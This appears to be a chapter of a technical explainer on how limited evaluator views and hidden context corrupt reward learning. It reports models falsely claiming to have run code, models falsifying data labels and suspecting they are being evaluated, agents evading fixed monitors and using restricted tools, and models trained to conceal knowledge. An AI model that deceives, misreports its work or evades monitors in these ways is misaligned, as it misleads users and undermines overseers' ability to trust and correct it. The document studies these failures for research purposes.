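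In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research lab Transluce reported that o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned these claims, the model defended them by making up more details, such as a laptop it had used to run the program. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, made such claims more often than its other models. This fits the idea that training on final answers contributes to these false claims, but the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

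Transluce also suggested a cause involving the policy's inputs. The system discarded o3's reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how the model had reached an answer, it could no longer see that reasoning, though it could still have said that it didn't know.

OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts. o3 still gave confident answers about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Poor chart reading can't explain these answers, because a model doesn't need to read charts to admit that an image is missing. But the test doesn't show whether the confident answers came from pretraining or from later training in which nearly every question had an answer worth guessing.

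A model's written reasoning can sometimes show whether a false claim was an honest mistake. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They note that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done something beyond its abilities, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a tendency to please the user or deliberate deception. They think reasoning models' responses to certain difficult requests often reveal deliberate deception. They suggest that OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules could cause this behavior, but they also list other hypotheses and propose experiments to distinguish between them. Reasoning that contradicts the answer is evidence against an honest mistake, but it doesn't show which part of training caused the behavior.

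Wen and colleagues looked for similar evidence in a network's internal activity. They adapted a detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. The RLHF-trained model may not have distinguished its correct programs from its flawed ones internally, or the detector may have picked up a signal specific to the deliberately trained model, and the test can't show which explanation is right.

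### Measured rates in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of false reporting. One counts misleading statements in a model's final message after a coding task, including false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. The other counts how often the final message fails to mention that the search tool was unavailable, on tasks that would normally require a web search. The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was, with both models at maximum reasoning effort.

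| Older and newer model | Misleading coding reports | Unmentioned search failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Nearly 8 times | Nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | More than 3 times | Nearly 3 times |

The last two rows come from slightly updated versions of the tests. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. The underlying rates therefore don't describe ordinary use.

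Greater ability probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and slightly worse on a test of debugging research code, but it made far fewer false reports. OpenAI describes changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so this comparison isn't enough to determine how much the grading contributed.

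To test the models in a setting closer to normal work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff and had each model produce a new final turn, while another model simulated tool responses. An automated monitor flagged low-severity problems in 13.62% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Typical problems include overstated confidence and exaggerated success, but the flags cover 11 categories of misbehavior, so false reports alone must be less common than these totals. The monitor is also a labeler and can make mistakes.

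Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether models would falsify data labels in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). In some cases, Astra repeated the false claims when a person asked about them, or withheld a correction.

In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 falsifications. The change suggests that Astra could label the data correctly, but it doesn't show why Astra had falsified labels before.

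Apollo warned against drawing strong conclusions from the low rate. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it doesn't.

None of these tests isolates how the information available to the grader affects false reports. A direct experiment would train copies of one model with two different graders. Both graders would apply the same standard of honesty, but only one would also see the tool log. If false claims became rarer only under the grader with the log, the other grader's lack of access to it would explain why they persisted. Li and colleagues come closer to this comparison by training agents alongside a monitor that receives the full trajectory.

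## Giving the labeler a fuller view

A second camera beside the robot hand would have shown the gap between its fingers and the ball. A sharper camera in the original position would have added detail but little information about depth. Extra information corrects a labeler's scores only if the labeler can process it and it distinguishes outcomes that differ in value but previously looked the same.

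### More cameras, logs and time

Evaluators need the second camera for only some clips. In the earlier example, honest grasping had an observed value of 0.48 and faking had 0.76. Suppose evaluators give each clip a numerical score, and a side view shows them whether the grasp is real in a random fraction f of episodes. Honest grasping then scores 0.48 + 0.12f on average, because evaluators stop doubting the real grasps they can check, and faking scores 0.76(1 − f). Honest grasping scores higher once f exceeds about 0.32. This assumes that the reward model's inputs distinguish the two behaviors, that the robot can't predict which episodes evaluators will see from the side, and that it doesn't learn to hover in a way that looks right from both angles.

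Logs work best when the agent doesn't control them. If the system keeps a complete record for labelers, the agent in the CUDA example gains nothing by discarding its error messages. The agent in the NumPy example gets credit for a successful installation without cluttering the user's log, so it has no reason for overjustification.

If Wen and colleagues had let their readers finish each passage instead of stopping them after three minutes, the readers would have made about a fifth as many judgments per hour. The study doesn't show how many errors the extra time would have prevented.

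More time doesn't help people who can't interpret what they see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR data (distances measured with a laser) to a person. The person receives everything the drone's AI system receives but can't make sense of the LiDAR points, so the AI system may have a much better idea of the size and distance of nearby objects.

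A little extra information can make a judgment worse. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI judge scored 2,849 actions from 167 recorded episodes, first with only the history before each action, then with the immediate result added, then with increasing amounts of what followed. In one episode, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold before correcting itself. When the judge received the immediate results, its score for putting the cold mug away rose to 0.90, and its score for opening the microwave fell to 0.18. The microwave score recovered to 0.66 once the record included the heating, and to 0.76 with the full episode. Across all episodes, adding immediate results moved actions by an average of 1.95 places in the judge's ranking, but that average doesn't measure how often the new ranking was better.

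### Judging after the consequences

Chatbot users usually rate an answer before acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such ratings can mislead when the consequences come later. The user has to predict how useful the advice will be, and the chatbot can influence that prediction.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting judgments after the labeler has seen what the chatbot's advice led to. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they use simulated ones. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model produces the outcome, and an evaluator then compares the chatbot's answers.

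What the chatbot said should affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the user did. Developers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise, a chatbot's false praise for a television might lead the simulator to portray the television as better than it is. The chatbot may still learn to give bad advice if the simulator is wrong for other reasons, but it can't increase its reward by feeding the simulator false claims.

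The main experiment used a simulated shop. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, while the customer knew only what they needed, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement was worth −1. The value of a suitable product was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest was worth 1. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the evaluator and supplied 10,000 training comparisons.

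When the evaluator judged immediately, satisfaction rose during training but the true value of the customers' decisions fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them qualified.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios, with 10 people per chatbot in each scenario. Participants chose from preset questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

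| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a survey at the end of the conversation would not have shown the difference. Customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average by buying nothing.

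The study's training labels came from a language model, so it gives more direct evidence for using hindsight to evaluate chatbots than for using it to collect human training labels. Even with hindsight, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot could talk them out of a suitable product without their finding out. Buyers learned whether their product was suitable, but not whether a cheaper one would have been.

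Consequences are also easy to simulate in the shop, because they follow from a table of product features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. A security flaw in a program might cause no trouble for years, and a simulator that doesn't detect the flaw can't show the evaluator its effects.

### Many cheap labels and a few informed ones

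If a fuller view is too expensive for every label, developers can pay for it on some of them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between cheap labels and good ones. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to classify answers as right or wrong, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The cheap labels came from a much smaller model, and the good ones were the data sets' own answers.

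The table shows the best division they found when a good label costs 1 unit and a cheap label costs 0.1.

| Budget | Share of labels that are cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A small budget buys too few good labels to teach the task, so quantity matters more than quality. Cheap labels are a waste when the budget is large, and a mixture works best in between. At a budget of 257, the best mixture contains about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, with roughly half the budget spent on each.

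Larger models need fewer good labels, probably because they already know more about the task. GPT-4o mini reached 92% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with as few as 10 good labels. Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's training service may have contributed to this.

These results may not carry over to labelers with a restricted view. A small model's mistakes may be scattered across many kinds of question, whereas evaluators watching the robot hand through one camera all mistake hovering for grasping. More of their labels would reinforce this error in the reward model. A few labels from people with a side view could correct it, but only if the sample includes enough fake grasps.

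The choice of sample therefore matters. One method in the study bought good labels for the examples the model was least certain about after its first round of training. At a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the variation between runs. The method could fail badly on the robot hand, because a reward model trained on consistent mistakes isn't uncertain about them. Checking the clips with the highest predicted reward would be more likely to find fakes.

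*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to use labels of different quality. During training, the model receives a description of how good the oversight is, and in deployment, developers ask it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. This avoids teaching the model a blend of good and bad judgments. But nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to infer what such an evaluator would want from its own knowledge.

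### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may have information that no available view would show a person. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery using a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage this second model scores highly.

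Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, and in that sense it has the information that the diamond is gone.

Developers could try adding a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones.

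But two different reporters would give the same answers in the easy cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor knows. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. When the footage would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. Training on the easy cases therefore does not favor the direct translator.

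Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator a higher score than the direct translator, which is the reporter that training is meant to produce. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 easy cases, the direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000 because it also predicts people's mistakes.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu support installing many independent sensors, but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool them all, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They also consider three ways of producing better labels:

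- **A person operates the vault and tries to fool the observers.** The operator knows which trick was used and can label the case correctly. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.
- **AI assistants teach people what they are missing.** This extends what people can label, but a network might learn useful facts much more cheaply than assistants could discover and explain them. Human understanding would then fall behind unless developers spent far more on computation.
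- **People adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage.** That model might describe everything in unfamiliar terms and contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People could then predict the footage but not answer the question they care about.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a proposal as soon as it finds a plausible case in which the proposal fails. Its arguments therefore show that methods that give the labeler a fuller view can produce a human simulator, not that they usually will.

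### Where the problem stands in 2026

The problem remains open, although its limits are now clearer. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that instead gives the evaluator's best guess, because the evaluator may not be human. They prove two results about training that rewards answers matching that guess.

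Theorem 5.1 shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The robot hand's evaluators made mistakes of this kind, approving hovering whenever it looked like grasping.

Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training, it may still produce an evaluation simulator. Giving the labeler a better view can therefore stop training from favoring dishonest answers, but correct labels alone can't guarantee honest answers.

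The second theorem doesn't show how likely this failure is. Real training methods favor some of the networks that fit the data over others, and they might happen to favor direct translation. Developers might also use a network's internal activity to choose between systems that behave identically, which the theorem doesn't rule out. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't consider a system that has no concept of a diamond.

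Researchers have made progress in experiments where they already know the answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested ways to recover facts about sensitive topics that Qwen3 models had learned but were trained to conceal. The most effective were writing the start of the model's answer for it, giving it a few example exchanges and training it further to be honest. The best methods also worked on larger open-weight models.

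Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a harder test for methods that extract a model's hidden knowledge. They trained models to withhold knowledge when the overseer appears not to have the answer, and to cooperate otherwise. The models also had to retain that knowledge while resisting attempts to extract it. The strongest model resisted extraction much better than earlier ones, which makes it more useful for testing but also shows that existing extraction methods are easy to block.

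In both cases, the researchers have an answer key to check whether a method worked, but the owner of the diamond doesn't. A method that works on secrets the researchers already know could still fail on secrets nobody has confirmed.

### A monitor that reads the whole trajectory

Often the missing evidence is in a record that nobody has time to read. Li and colleagues train a second model, the monitor, to read it. The agent completes a task and receives the usual reward, R_obs, which depends only on a partial view such as the final answer. The monitor then receives the whole trajectory and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's report and gives it a score, V:

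| Trajectory | Monitor's report | Score V |
|---|---|---|
| Contains deception | Correctly exposes it | +c |
| Contains no deception | Correctly reports none | 0 |
| Either | Anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception | −c |

The monitor's payoff is V, and the agent's payoff is R_obs − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. During training, negative values of V count as zero in the agent's payoff, so the agent gets no bonus when the monitor makes a mistake.

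Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the monitor gives the best possible report on every trajectory, including those the agent never produces, and the agent chooses its best policy against that monitor. Their Theorem 1 assumes a perfect verifier and at least one honest policy, π*, with the highest true value. Every equilibrium is then honest if each dishonest policy π satisfies

λ × (average verified penalty for π) > [J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)].

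The right-hand side is the extra benefit that π gets from the evaluator's errors, which was 0.88 for the robot hand that faked its grasps. If c is 1 and the monitor exposes every fake grasp, the condition holds for any λ above 0.88. But any λ above 0.28 would be enough, because that is the difference between the two observed values. The condition is stricter than necessary because the proof leaves out the true value that faking loses.

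Theorem 2 allows the verifier to make errors. Let ε be the largest amount by which its average score for any report on any trajectory differs from the correct score. The theorem requires ε < c/2 and a stricter condition on the penalty. If the agent is innocent, a correct report should score 0 and a false accusation −c. An error of ε could lower the first score and raise the second, so the correct report is certain to score higher only if 2ε < c, or ε < c/2. With c = 1 and ε = 0.6, a correct report might score −0.6 and a false accusation −0.4, which would teach the monitor to accuse innocent agents.

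To reduce errors, the monitor has to quote the suspicious behavior and the evidence, then explain the connection in one sentence. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record. The verifier, Qwen3-8B, then reasons about whether they support the accusation. This takes a lot of extra computation because every update of the monitor requires new reports and verdicts, and the agent's update requires another round.

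### Results in three settings

The experiments used three small models as agents, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

In the role-playing setting, the agent's instructions include a private work log that describes something it did wrong. For example, the agent recommended products to earn secret commissions, and a user who doesn't know this asks why all the recommendations come from one expensive brand. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged how deceptive the answers were and agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

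In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions by searching documents and gets a reward for a correct answer. It can also use Insider Lookup, a tool that returns the correct answer but that the instructions reserve for internal staff. In WebShop, the agent chooses among about 1.18 million products and has two similarly restricted tools. Compliant success means completing the task without using a restricted tool.

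The table compares training on the task reward alone, training with a fixed monitor, and training with a monitor that learns alongside the agent. Both monitors read the whole trajectory and use the same verifier.

| Measure and agent | Task reward only | Fixed monitor | Learning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, deception: Gemma-3-4B | 93.4% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Role-playing, deception: Qwen3-4B | 76.7% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
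| Role-playing, deception: Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| SearchQA, compliant success: Gemma-3-4B | 0.0% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| SearchQA, compliant success: Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| SearchQA, compliant success: Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.4% |
| WebShop, compliant success: Gemma-3-4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.2% |
| WebShop, compliant success: Qwen3-4B | 1.6% | 14.1% | 79.7% |
| WebShop, compliant success: Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 80.5% | 85.9% |

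The fixed monitor's results show that access to the whole record isn't enough. Li and colleagues found that agents trained against fixed monitors eventually discovered wording that got past them. Once one such answer earned a high reward, training made it more common. A monitor that keeps learning can respond to the new wording.

Li and colleagues report improvements of 26.0% in role-playing, 15.3% in SearchQA and 39.8% in WebShop over the strongest alternative. These figures are percentage points averaged over the three agents. For Qwen3-8B in WebShop, the improvement is only 5.4 points, and each of the two results being compared has a reported margin of ±7 to 8 points.

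SearchQA mostly tests whether agents obey a rule. After training on the task reward alone, the agents used Insider Lookup in nearly every episode but concealed this in only 5% to 15% of episodes, so an evaluator who read only the source statement would have caught most of the violations. The learning monitor reduced both use and concealment to about zero.

In role-playing, the reward model received the complete transcript, including the private work log and the agent's reasoning, so its view wasn't restricted in the usual sense. Li and colleagues argue that it wasn't capable enough to tell a frank confession from a clever excuse. That is plausible, but training on its scores didn't consistently encourage deception. The deception rate rose from 88.3% to 93.4% for Gemma, but fell from 80.9% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.0% to 30.9% for Qwen3-8B.

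The Qwen3-8B agent did about as well with a monitor of only 3 billion parameters, showing 5.6% deception in role-playing and 85.2% compliant success in WebShop. This is encouraging for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, but the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the same model the agent started from.

### What the guarantees assume

The reported verifier errors don't show that the system meets the condition ε < c/2, because they are averages and the theorem concerns the worst case. For three verifiers, Li and colleagues report values of ε/c between 0.176 and 0.485, all below the limit of 0.5. Each value is twice the larger of the verifier's two average error rates, one for rejecting valid accusations and the other for approving invalid ones.

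A verifier that rejects 24% of valid accusations might have a 24% chance of error on each one, which gives an ε/c of 0.48. Or it might always reject the same 24%, so that its score for those accusations is off by 2c, four times the limit. Training rewards the agent for finding deceptions that the verifier consistently misses, so the agent can learn to exploit them even when the average error looks safe.

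The scoring scale also differs from the theory. The verifier scores an unsupported accusation 0, the same as a correct report of no deception, whereas the theorem requires −c. A score of 0 doesn't penalize the agent, but the mismatch means the theorem doesn't apply to the system as built, even if the verifier follows its scale perfectly.

The size of the penalty also needs more care. Li and colleagues state that any λ above 1 cancels the gain from deception when task rewards lie between 0 and 1. That holds for clear deception, which scores 1. A less clear but still well-supported case scores only 0.5, so λ must exceed 2 to make such deception a net loss when it raises the task reward from 0 to 1. If the verifier sometimes misses the deception, λ must be even higher.

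Training may not reach an equilibrium. The convergence proof requires a monitor that gives only the best reports, but a language model assigns a nonzero probability to every possible text. The proof also assumes that the learning process reaches the same stable end point from any start. Li and colleagues call convergence in practice an open problem.

Finally, the monitor can expose only what the record contains. In these experiments, the work log described the wrongdoing and the tool's instructions stated the rule, so the monitor could quote both. A monitor for the robot hand would need some record of whether the fingers touched the ball. If the robot had no contact sensor and the only camera was in front, the monitor would have no better way to tell than the original evaluators did.

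## When the labeler knows something the reward model is not given

A second camera helps an evaluator who sees too little, but not a reward model that lacks information the labelers already have, as the feeding robot's reward model lacked data about the food. Suppose a company tells its labelers to favor thorough answers and later tells them to favor brief ones, and the labelers follow their instructions correctly each time. If the company pools the labels and the reward model receives only prompts and answers, the model has to learn from choices that seem to contradict each other.

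Siththaranjan and colleagues call the instructions in this example hidden context, because they affect the labels but never reach the reward model. A user's income can be hidden context too. Differences in taste also count, but they are disagreements about what people want, which no missing fact would settle.

In the formal version, an option a (a prompt together with an answer) has a value u(a, z) that depends on the context z. The context varies from label to label with fixed probabilities. The labeler knows z and picks the option with the higher value, so the labels are inconsistent only because the context changes. The reward model must give each option a single score, and its data contain only p(a, b), the share of comparisons between a and b in which the labeler picks a.

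### How one score replaces many

With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over every pair, the learned scores rank the n options by their Borda count (Theorem 3.1):

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ p(a, b), summing over all options b.

An option's Borda count is its average win rate, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win. In the voting rule of the same name, each voter gives a candidate one point for every other candidate they rank below it.

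The proof follows from the loss function. At the minimum, a small change in any one score can't reduce the loss, and for each option a this implies

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Σ p(a, b), summing over all other options b.

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. Training therefore makes each option's predicted total match its actual total, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the option with more actual wins ends up with the higher score.

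Win rates leave out how much an option wins by. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count equals an option's average percentile rank across contexts. The best option in a context gets the same credit whether it is slightly or vastly better than the others.

### The college grant

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, or other content. Most users have high incomes and prefer the other content. Invented values show the problem:

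| Content | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The grant information has the higher expected utility (its value averaged over the contexts), but labelers prefer it in only 20% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it about 1.39 lower than the other content, and a policy trained on these scores leaves it out for everyone. This happens even though every label is correct, because the reward model doesn't receive the user's income.

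Neither more labels nor a larger benefit would help. Even if the information were worth 1,000 to low-income users, they would still choose it in the same 20% of comparisons. Some randomness in the choices helps a little, because the strength of a preference then affects how often people act on it. If users followed the Bradley–Terry rule, high-income users would choose the grant information 27% of the time and low-income users nearly always, or 41.5% overall. But low-income users can't choose it more than 100% of the time, so the grant information would lose no matter how much it was worth to them.

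Numerical ratings would preserve the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a model to ratings by least squares recovers each option's average value, here 2.0 and 0.8. This assumes everyone uses the same scale. Fitting by least squares also gives more influence to people with extreme valuations, which is right for the grant but, as the researchers point out, could be dangerous elsewhere.

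### When averaging is harmless

Theorem 3.2 shows that, even with hidden context, the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if the context acts like the same kind of noise on every option. This means that the difference between an option's value in a given context and its average value is independent across options and has the same distribution for all of them. A further condition rules out unusual distributions in which small differences in value never affect the choice. A distracted labeler who misjudges every answer to a similar degree would fit this description. The grant example doesn't, because income changes the value of the grant information by 10 and the value of the other content by only 1.

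It isn't enough for the majority to be right, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, whose values depend on the context as follows:

| Option | 60% of contexts | 30% of contexts | 10% of contexts | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. In every pair, the majority picks the option with the higher average value. B still gets the highest score, because its many wins over C make up for its losses to A.

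No algorithm that receives only comparisons, even unlimited ones, can always rank options correctly by expected utility (Theorem 3.4). The proof uses two options. A is always worth 0. B is worth 3 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half, so it is better on average. If B's values are instead 1 and −3, it is worse on average. Each option still wins half the comparisons, so the algorithm receives the same data in both cases and has to give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them.

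Similarly, if low-income users in the grant example valued the information at 3 instead of 10, the labels would be the same, but the information's average value would be 0.6 and leaving it out would be correct.

### What all contexts agree on

Some information does survive the averaging. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026), the hidden context is each user's goal, but all users want to avoid unsafe actions. Theorem 4.2 assumes that one unsafe action outweighs any possible difference in how well two trajectories serve a user's goal. Every user then prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and with unlimited data the reward model also scores any safe trajectory above any unsafe one.

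Their Theorem 4.3 describes the opposite extreme, in which one context takes over. With n options, the learned ranking is exactly that of a single context if its share of the data exceeds

(n − 1) / (N + n).

N is the smallest number of options that the dominant context ranks between any two options whose order the contexts disagree on. For the two options in the grant example, N is 0 and the threshold is 1/2, so the 80% majority decides the ranking. For the three options above, N is also 0 and the threshold is 2/3. The 60% of contexts that put A first fall short of it, which is consistent with B winning. With thousands of possible answers, the threshold can be close to 100%, so the theorem rarely guarantees that the dominant context decides the whole ranking. A context that decides only part of the ranking can still do damage. Lin and Brown trained a reward model for a simulated running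 task in which users who wanted a speed of 0 supplied ten times as much data as users who wanted a speed of 5. The model scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but gave slow trajectories too much reward.

### Two objectives in one data set

Chatbot labels often don't agree about safety in the way Lin and Brown assume. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set combines comparisons in which labelers chose the more helpful answer with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts isn't given the objective the labeler used for each comparison.

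Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of answers to such prompts, each with one safe answer and one that complied. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 and checked which answer in each pair the models scored higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with labelers about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

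| Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

An answer that complies is often more helpful than a refusal, so helpfulness and harmlessness labels often conflict on these pairs. The model trained on both kinds of labels recovered most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it scored the jailbroken answer higher almost seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness labels alone.

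The 25.1% comes from reward models trained on modified data, so it doesn't estimate the rate for models trained on the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness part of the original data tried to provoke harmful behavior, so a reward model could work out the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original labelers, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, though people agree with each other about as often on this data. The team also didn't train chatbots on the resulting rewards, so the experiment measures which responses the reward models score higher, not how often a chatbot would comply.

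### Learning a range of scores

If one score can't represent conflicting labels, a reward model could output a range instead. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each answer a probability distribution over scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts choices by

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

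where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, and predicts that the labeler will prefer whichever answer draws the higher one.

An answer gets a wide distribution if its win rate depends little on the quality of its opponents. The width reflects inconsistent labels rather than too few labels, so it remains even with unlimited data. In a simple simulation, the value of some options depended on a hidden coin flip. The method gave those options wide distributions and the others narrow ones.

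Developers can summarize the widths across a data set with r², the variance of the mean scores across answers divided by the total variance. It equals 1 if the reward model's inputs explain all the differences in value, and falls as hidden context matters more.

| Training labels | r², mean and deviation | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
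| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly show more hidden context in the combined data. But an r² of 0.53 is the result for the combined labels in one version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other, so a developer can't use a fixed r² threshold to detect hidden context. They would need a comparable data set with less hidden context as a reference.

The distributions also let the team score answers cautiously, by using the score at the first percentile instead of the mean. This score is low for any answer that the labels disagree about. With the categorical version, the change reduced the preference for jailbroken answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. With the other version, the preference fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy fell by 2 points. The whole benefit came from the cautious scoring, since both versions did worse than the standard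 reward model's 25.1% when they used the mean.

Scoring each option by a low percentile of its value, as a cautious reward model might, would make the grant example worse. Suppose the reward model somehow learned the true mean and standard deviation of each option's value, which are 2.0 and 4.0 for the grant information and 0.8 and 0.4 for the other content. The grant information has the higher mean. But the first percentile of a normal distribution is about 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, which gives −7.3 for the grant information and −0.1 for the other content, so the cautious score favors the other content. This scoring helps when labels disagree because an answer is harmful by one standard, but backfires when they disagree because the answer is extremely valuable to a few people.

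### What the spread cannot detect

A wide distribution shows that labels conflict but not why. The cause could be a second objective, a change in instructions or careless labeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest distributions to find the cause.

The method can't distinguish disagreement from indifference using a single pair of answers. If A wins 55% of the time, the formula fits equally well with a gap of 0.18 and standard deviations of 1, or with a gap of 1.8 and standard deviations of 10. Comparisons with other answers are needed to tell which is right. Theorem 3.4 also applies, because the method still learns only from comparisons.

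The most serious gap is context that never varies in the training data. If every labeler worked from the same instructions, the labels may be perfectly consistent and the distributions will be narrow, but the reward model will still be wrong once developers want something else. The labels for the robot hand would also look consistent, since all the evaluators watched through one camera.

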